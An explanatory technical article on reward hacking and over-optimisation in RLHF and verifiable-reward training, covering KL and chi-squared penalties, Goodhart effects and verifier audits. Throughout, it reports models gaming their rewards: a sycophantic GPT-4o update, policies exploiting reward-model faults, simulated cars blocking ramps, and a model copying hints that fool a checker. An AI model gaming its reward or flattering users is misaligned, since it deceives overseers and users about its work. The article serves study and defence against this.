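# Regularisation, clipping and off-policy monitoring as defences against reward hacking

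## What goes wrong when a system is trained on a learned reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical score for it and shifts towards whatever scored well. Reward hacking occurs when the system raises its score while doing the real task worse. This can happen because designers seldom know how to write the task down. The builders of a chatbot, for example, want helpful and honest answers, but no formula measures those qualities, and having people grade every answer that training produces is impractical. The builders therefore train a second network to predict people's grades and use its predictions as the score. Training can then reinforce bad answers that the second network mistakenly scores highly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's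 GPT-4o made the model so sycophantic that it applauded a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet".

Engineers defend against reward hacking by keeping the trained system close to an earlier version of itself, building scores that are harder to exploit, limiting how much one training step can change the system, and comparing its behaviour with something they already trust. What each defence can do depends on where it is applied in the training procedure.

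### Policies and rewards

A policy is the trained system, described as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses π(y|x) for the probability that a language model answers prompt x with response y. Training changes these probabilities.

The true reward is what the designers want from an output. They usually cannot measure it at scale, and sometimes cannot measure it at all, so they train the policy on a proxy reward, which is a score they can measure. A network fitted to human judgements to produce this score is called a reward model. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also count AI judges and automatic checkers such as unit tests as proxies. They argue that all these proxies share the weakness of reducing a complex objective to a single number, so that very different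 outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can receive the same score.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made learned rewards common. An early version for language models appeared in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used RLHF to summarise Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. InstructGPT's training begins with imitation. People write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to copy them. The resulting model is the starting policy, and usually also the reference policy, which is kept fixed so that engineers can measure later drift from it.

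To collect judgements, about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Liu and colleagues give a typical pair from a public dataset, in which two models are asked who the South African president is. The first names Jacob Zuma. The second names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check recent sources. The human prefers the second answer.

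**Fitting a reward model.** The network takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r(x, y). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Training adjusts the network until its predicted preferences match the ones people gave. Only the gaps matter, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

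**Optimising the policy.** People now leave the loop. The policy answers prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, makes high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues did not train on the bare score. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with the stated aim of mitigating over-optimisation of the reward model:

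$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The number β sets how heavily drift counts against the score.

Engineers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, refit the reward model and repeat the process. For InstructGPT, most comparisons came from policies trained by imitation, and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model is fitted to the kinds of answer people compared, but optimisation pushes the policy towards other kinds. According to Wang and colleagues, high scores go with real quality early in training, but this breaks down later, when the policy produces kinds of answer that the reward model's training data barely covered.

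Training on a learned reward can still be useful. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. But the reward signal is imprecise. The contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of people whose judgements they had trained on, and 70% accurate for other people.

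### KL divergence

The logarithm in the penalty above compares two probabilities for one answer. Averaged over all the answers that the trained policy gives, it becomes the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, the standard measure of how far a policy has drifted:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x) \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

To calculate the KL divergence of a new policy from the reference policy, we sample outputs from the new policy, divide each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the new policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gave half the time, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the reference policy gave that answer once in a thousand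 times, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

As Lambert notes, "KL distance" is not a true distance, because its value depends on which policy supplies the outputs. Swapping the two policies in the last example makes the divergence infinite, because the reference policy gives answers that the new one never gives. RLHF normally averages over the new policy's outputs, which makes the measure sensitive to answers that used to be rare. Estimating it this way also takes little computation, since engineers can sample answers from the policy in training, look up their probabilities under both models and average the difference between the log probabilities. Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

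### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Researchers use these words loosely, along with "reward gaming", "specification gaming" and others. Two of them need keeping apart.

Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of their reward model, optimising some more strongly than others, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preference. Over-optimisation differs from over-fitting, in which a system does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the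 proxy reward even on new prompts, but that reward doesn't fully match the true one.

Human judgements are too expensive for mapping the effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this 6-billion-parameter model, called a gold reward model, as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. On those labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A gold model lets researchers measure the "true" reward at every point of a training run, but it is itself only a network fitted to human comparisons, so a policy that fools it would still appear to do well.

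A definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for how far the true reward must fall, since a policy slightly worse than the best one reached in training may still be far better than the initial policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which has no threshold. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks it below. Few proxies are unhackable under this definition. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy alike or one of them is constant.

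Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore tie the definition to a reference policy, which they call the base policy. Their definition has two parts. A score counts as a proxy at all only if it correlates positively with the true reward on what the reference policy does; that excludes scores which were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. And hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

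$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

Here J is the average reward a policy earns and R is the true reward. Below the threshold, the designers would have done better not to train. Proofs in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rely on the same definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on proxy rewards in simulated tasks. In one, a few self-driving cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which tracks commuting time fairly well under normal driving. Cars trained on average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved quickly, but the cars on the ramps never moved, and the true reward fell from about −2,280 under the reference policy to −57,380. In their RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model as the gold standard,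 unrestrained training lowered the score from 16.37 to 9.16. Both results meet the definition of reward hacking by a wide margin.

### A toy example

A small example shows how this can happen with a reward model that looks excellent. Suppose an assistant gives three kinds of answer. Under the reference policy, 49.95% are good, 49.95% are poor, and 0.1% are exploit answers, which are useless text that triggers a fault in the reward model. Their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, but the reward model scores them 1, 0 and 6.

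Someone who wants to check the reward model before training would draw answers from the assistant and compare scores with careful human grades. The average true reward is 0.4995 and the average score 0.5055. The correlation is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$\frac{0.247}{0.500 \times 0.529} \approx 0.93$$

This is the same correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues require of a proxy and use in a theorem, and few people would reject a reward model with a correlation of 0.93. When one of two answers is truly better, the reward model ranks them correctly 99.8% of the time, so checking its accuracy on pairs would not raise an alarm either. The figures of around 70% for InstructGPT's reward models are not directly comparable, because human disagreement limits them. A sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing no exploit answer, in which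 case the scores agree perfectly with the truth.

A simple model of training on the score multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(t × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The number t represents the amount of optimisation.

| t | Good | Poor | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.77 | 64.2% | 29.7% | 6.0% | 1.00 | 0.64 |
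| 1 | 60.1% | 22.1% | 17.8% | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 20.6% | 4.6% | 74.7% | 4.69 | 0.21 |
| no limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 6.00 | 0.00 |

At first the exploit answer is so rare that training mostly replaces poor answers with good ones, and the true reward climbs to 0.64. After t = 0.77 the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is over-optimisation. At t = 1 the assistant is still better than it was at the start, so this is not yet reward hacking by the definition above. It becomes reward hacking at about t = 1.17, when the true reward drops below its starting value of 0.4995. Neither change can be detected from the proxy reward alone, because it rises throughout.

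The example is contrived, since real reward models have many small faults rather than one large one, and real policies choose among more than three answers. But it shows a gap in the evidence. The correlation describes the answers that the reference policy gives, so a fault in one answer out of a thousand lowers it only slightly unless the faulty score is extreme. If the exploit answer had scored 60 instead of 6, the correlation would have been about 0.23, and a sample large enough to contain such answers would have exposed the fault. A score of 6 leaves the correlation high but is still large enough for training to steer the policy towards the exploit answer.

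### Where the defences act

A defence can act on the score, on a single update, on the policy as a whole, or afterwards on logged or live data, and this choice determines what information it can use. PPO, for instance, already discourages large steps, but Gao and colleagues point out that it compares the policy with a recent version of itself, not with the initial one. They also warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. In the table, chi-squared divergence is a measure of drift that penalises making rare outputs common much more severely than KL does, and off-policy evaluation means using data from one policy to estimate how another would perform.

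| Defence | Where it acts | What it measures | What it misses by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on drift (KL, chi-squared) | Whole policy | How far probabilities have moved from the reference policy | Whether a move is for better or worse; harm that needs little movement |
| Sturdier, rescaled or clipped reward | Reward | The score of an output, or disagreement among several reward models | Exploits with ordinary-looking scores; errors that all the models share |
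| Update clipping | Single update | An output's probability under the new policy, divided by that under the policy that produced it | Drift that builds up over many small updates; faults in the reward |
| Baseline comparator | Live or logged outputs | The gap between the policy and a trusted policy, reference answer or control group | Harm that the chosen yardstick does not register |
| Off-policy evaluation | Logged data | Recorded outcomes, reweighted to match the new policy | Outputs that the logging policy never produced |

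## How much protection does a KL penalty give?

For any given reward model, we can calculate exactly which policy does best under a KL penalty. The penalty's effect on the true reward is harder to establish, because it depends on where the reward model is wrong.

### The best policy under the penalty

Averaged over the policy's answers, InstructGPT's penalised reward becomes the standard objective:

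$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy that maximises F has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1.

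To check that this is the maximum, rearrange the formula so that r(x,y) = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. The reference policy cancels out:

$$F(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so F is largest when π = π\*.

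*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses this formula to compare two outputs a and b. Z cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

We can apply this to the toy assistant described earlier, whose rare exploit answers score 6, against 1 for good answers and 0 for poor ones. The best policies for three values of β are:

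| β | Good | Poor | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.3% | 37.2% | 1.5% | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 60.1% | 22.1% | 17.8% | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 97.5% | 5.87 | 0.02 | 6.63 |

Halving β from 2 to 1 hardly changes the true reward, but halving it again to 0.5 removes almost all of the reward. The drop is sudden because the formula depends on β exponentially. The exploit answer scores 5 points more than a good one, so the formula multiplies its odds relative to a good answer by e^(5/β), which is 12 at β = 2, 148 at β = 1 and 22,026 at β = 0.5. Under the reference policy, the exploit answer is 500 times rarer than a good one. A factor of 148 still leaves it rarer than a good answer, but a factor of 22,026 makes it 44 times more common.

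The two kinds of answer become equally common at β ≈ 0.8. That threshold depends on how rare the exploit is and how far the reward model overrates it, and an engineer choosing β knows neither. The threshold falls slowly as the exploit gets rarer. If the exploit answer made up one in a million answers instead of one in a thousand, the threshold would fall to about 0.38. Doubling the score gap would double the threshold.

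These policies all lie on the path in the earlier table, because t, the amount of optimisation, equals 1/β. In this example, the penalty therefore determines where on the path the policy stops but does not lead to a better path.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues found something similar in real training runs in 2022. Using their gold reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, they compared reinforcement learning with PPO to best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one that the proxy reward model scores highest. It involves no training, and its KL divergence depends only on n. The divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

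One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which the gold model rated at 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a passage about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge answer but a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single question are noisy, though, and from 30,000 answers the reward model picked one about a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge.

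Averaged over many questions, the gold scores followed smooth curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the initial policy's score set to zero, the fitted curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - b \log d)$$

The constants α and b differ between the two methods. (b is written as β in the paper and is unrelated to the weight of the penalty.) Roughly, α measures the gain from each step away from the initial policy, and b measures how quickly the gains turn into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to the policy leaving the range of answers on which the reward model was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

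Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2b) and returns to zero at d = α/b. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/b). Over-optimisation begins at the peak and becomes reward hacking when the curve returns to zero. Because KL is the square of d, the return to zero comes at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, if the curves hold that far out.

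We have some reason to trust the best-of-n curve, because its form was guessed from values of n up to 1,000 and then predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable. It cannot be right close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite, and the paper warns that other training settings may produce other trends.

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so their curves peaked later and higher. Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so an engineer can't apply a safe number of nats from one method to another.

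To test the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained policies with several penalty weights, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A run with a strong penalty settled at a lower KL, but its gold score there was no better than that of an unpenalised run at the same KL. However, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues liken the penalty's effect on the gold score to that of early stopping, and leave the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning experiments.

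Early stopping still gives some protection, because a run that settles near the peak ends up with a better policy than one that continues past it. This probably explains why other experiments favour the penalty. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but increased the policy's win rate. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also reports that PPO on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. Neither result contradicts the 2022 finding, which concerns policies at equal KL, because these experiments compared the policies that different penalty settings produced. However, the peak shows up only in the true reward, so engineers need human judgements or some other outside measure to know which β stops the run near it.

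Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's own limit on large policy updates also indirectly slows the drift from the initial policy. This seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they did not know why.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on people's preferences, with no reward model in between. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, and it comes from the formula for π\*. Rearranged as above, the formula expresses an answer's reward through its probabilities under the two policies. In the gap between two answers' rewards, the awkward term β log Z cancels:

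$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference in reward between the two answers. DPO therefore adjusts the policy's own probabilities until they predict which answer people preferred, and β still controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

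Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that over-optimisation occurs even without a reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones, in place of a gold reward model. As the policies moved away from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. Runs with a small β often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation under IPO.

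The 2022 reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result only weakly supports the curve's exact shape. The rise and then fall in win rates is better established, since it appeared with all three methods.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, and two people disagree about which is better. Any policy that gives the two answers equal probability then minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives each almost none and puts nearly all its probability on a third answer that no one has rated. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so there are many unrated answers that could receive this probability.

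### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined whether over-optimisation curves must turn downwards, as they do in these experiments. They split the proxy reward into the true reward V and an error X, and found that the answer depends largely on how often X takes extreme values.

In one harmless case, V and X are independent over the reference policy's answers, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best policy multiplies an answer's probability by e^((V+X)/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). The first factor raises the average of V by 1/β, and the second raises the average of X by the same amount. Half of any gain in the proxy reward is therefore a gain in true reward, and weakening the penalty always increases the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy's true reward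 grows without limit as β falls towards zero if V and X are independent and light-tailed (extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast) and V has no upper limit.

Heavy-tailed errors behave differently. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax), however small a is. Under such errors, a policy can gain a lot of proxy reward with very little KL. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of all answers whose error exceeds t to c/t. The average error rises by roughly c or more, since a fraction c/t of the answers now contributes at least t each. The cost in KL is at most about

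$$\frac{c}{t} \times \log \frac{1}{P(X > t)}$$

where P(X > t) is the chance that the reference policy produces such an answer. As t increases, the first factor shrinks in proportion. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero. If the tail is exponential, the logarithm grows as fast as t, and the cost stays where it is.

With c = 10, we can compare errors whose chance of exceeding x is x⁻³, which is heavy-tailed, with errors for which it is e⁻ˣ:

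| Threshold t | New probability of answers above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Every policy in the table gains about 10 points of proxy reward or more. With heavy tails and the higher threshold, the policy is almost indistinguishable from the reference policy, because 99,999 answers in 100,000 come from the same range as before. Its true reward is therefore almost unchanged, as long as true reward is light-tailed. Larger values of c and t can give any amount of proxy reward at any KL above zero. With heavy tails, the formula for the best policy also fails, because Z is infinite for every β.

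Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It need not count as reward hacking under the definition used here, because the true reward may stay level with that of the reference policy even as the proxy reward soars.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. When training maximises reward minus β times KL, they think it more likely that the reward and the KL both grow very large, in which case the true reward may grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL near a fixed target, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did. A policy already at that target can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme and offsetting the added KL by letting its ordinary answers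 get worse.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama. The smaller model's scores on random tokens were roughly normal, as were Starling's scores on the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

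Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, so Llama would almost never write it. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of more than 13 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02.

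So these two reward models showed little sign of the danger. But the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Results from two reward models also may not hold for all later ones.

Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because a reward with a fixed maximum cannot have a heavy tail. They add that a cap can backfire when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system whose reward is capped at a certain profit has no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

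Capping also doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. In the toy example no score exceeds 6, yet at β = 0.5 almost every answer is an exploit. This happens because the large error falls on a worthless answer, so the error and the true reward are not independent. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed, and they suspect that dependence of this kind also explains why the curves of 2022 turned down. Over-optimisation can happen even if errors average zero at every level of quality. If the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones, the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers.

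Independence is therefore the weakest assumption in the reassuring half of the theory, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so well. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) restates the result and proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, another measure of distance between policies, which limits the influence of extreme scores.

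### Training without the penalty

Much recent training of reasoning models uses a checker in place of a reward model. The checker compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a program against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the KL-penalised objective as standard for RLVR but sets the penalty coefficient β to zero, citing two 2025 papers as precedents.

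The case for dropping the penalty is that a checker comparing answers with known solutions may not need it to stay accurate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs, so keeping the policy close to those outputs keeps the reward model accurate. The checker did not learn from any outputs, so its accuracy has no particular reason to decline as the policy moves away.

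The same paper notes that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the formula for the best policy implies that the odds of a correct answer can rise by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the success rate can rise to 99.6%, but if it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the rate can only reach about 2%. So even a mild penalty holds the policy back on the hardest problems, where reasoning training has most to gain. Engineers also have to keep the reference model loaded and compute its probabilities for every sampled answer.

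Researchers differ on whether to use a KL penalty. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes it as "commonly added" in RLVR. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps it to limit drift and to stabilise training on the small datasets typical of verifiable tasks. Some researchers have also dropped it from training on human preferences. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) argues that holding a policy near its reference can suppress valuable improvements. It corrects the reward instead, and uses KL only to measure how far the policy has drifted.

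### Distance and direction

The argument for dropping the penalty assumes that the checker is right, or at least that it doesn't get worse as the policy changes. But checkers have gaps too. For example, a program can pass every available test and still fail on inputs the tests don't cover.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, gave a language model with half a billion parameters the task of replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model first learned from a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The task is artificial,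 and the experiment compares training with and without audits, so it doesn't measure the effect of a KL penalty. It does show that a simple, fixed, automatic reward can still train a model to do the wrong thing.

What would a KL penalty add in such a case? Moya and colleagues prove that it limits how far the policy can move. Under idealised training, which follows the exact gradient in continuous time, the penalised objective never decreases. If training starts from the reference policy and the checker accepts a fraction p₀ of answers at the start, then

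$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{1 - p_0}{\beta}$$

because the reward can rise by 1 − p₀ at most, and the penalty can never cost more than the reward has gained. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, turns this into a limit on hacks, which here means wrong answers that the checker accepts. Their probability can change by no more than the square root of half the KL divergence.

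This guarantee is weak at ordinary penalty weights. Suppose the reference policy gives correct answers 30% of the time, hacks 30% and rejected answers 40%, so that p₀ = 0.6. With β = 0.1, the KL limit is 4 nats and the limit on the change in the hack rate is above 100 percentage points, so it provides no constraint. Lowering this limit to 10 percentage points would require β = 20, at which the policy would learn almost nothing. The true change may be much smaller than the limit.

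Moya and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the penalty bounds "how much the policy changes, not the direction of that change". In their proof, they consider two worlds in which the checker accepts exactly the same answers, but the accepted answers that are correct in one world are hacks in the other. The rewards, the penalty and every update are the same in both worlds, so any update that makes hacks rarer in the first makes correct answers rarer in the second. Therefore, no method that uses only the policy and the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking the loss of correct answers.

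This is a result about guarantees, and a KL penalty can still help on a particular task. The formula for the best policy under the penalty suggests that it helps by keeping correct answers and hacks, which earn the same reward, in the proportion they had under the reference policy. In the example with 30% of each, both would rise towards 50%. Without the penalty, that proportion can change. In a simple three-answer model, Moya and colleagues show that training favours whichever accepted answer is already more common, so a small initial lead for hacks grows.

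But a pull towards the reference policy's proportions brings hacks back if the current policy already prefers correct answers more strongly than the reference policy does. Moya and colleagues give an example of this.

Their own remedy is to audit accepted answers to find out which are really correct. In the digit task, they used the audit results to lower the probability of hacks, after removing any part of the adjustment that would slow the growth in accepted answers overall. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the model's answers on test prompts were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Auditing was easy here because each digit has a known right value, but it would take much more work for an essay or a large program. The theory behind the method also assumes that the audits are accurate and cover every kind of hack that the policy produces.

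## Do other penalties work better than KL?

A KL penalty only lightly penalises making a rare output common, which is how the toy assistant came to give mostly exploit answers. Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing KL with chi-squared divergence, which penalises this change far more heavily. In tasks with many steps, they also compare the situations that the trained and reference policies reach, not only their actions. Another method, gradient regularisation, needs no reference policy and steers training away from places where the score changes sharply. Both approaches have outperformed KL penalties in experiments, though only in simulators and on language models of up to 3 billion parameters.

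### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee depends on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on what the reference policy does. For the toy assistant, r ≈ 0.93. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - 1\right]$$

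Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, J for the average reward a policy earns, and σ for a reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. The theorem says that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

for any policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does. The left side is the true improvement, which nobody can measure during training. The right side needs only the proxy's gain, the divergence and r. If it is positive, the true reward has risen.

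To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a leftover term with mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to another policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The leftover term therefore contributes at most √((1−r²)χ²) to the proxy's gain. The rest is r times the true gain, so dividing by r gives the bound.

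We can apply the bound to the policies that the KL penalty produced for the toy assistant. Gains are in standard deviations.

| β | Proxy gain | Chi-squared | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.25 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 31.7 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | 10.14 | 949 | −0.96 | −0.95 |

The proxy gain is highest at β = 0.5, but the bound turns negative there, which signals the collapse. The bound is unusually close to the true gain in this example because the reward model has a single fault and training pushes the policy straight towards it. With many small faults that partly cancel out, the bound could be much too pessimistic.

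Rescaling the right side and dropping constants gives an objective for training:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

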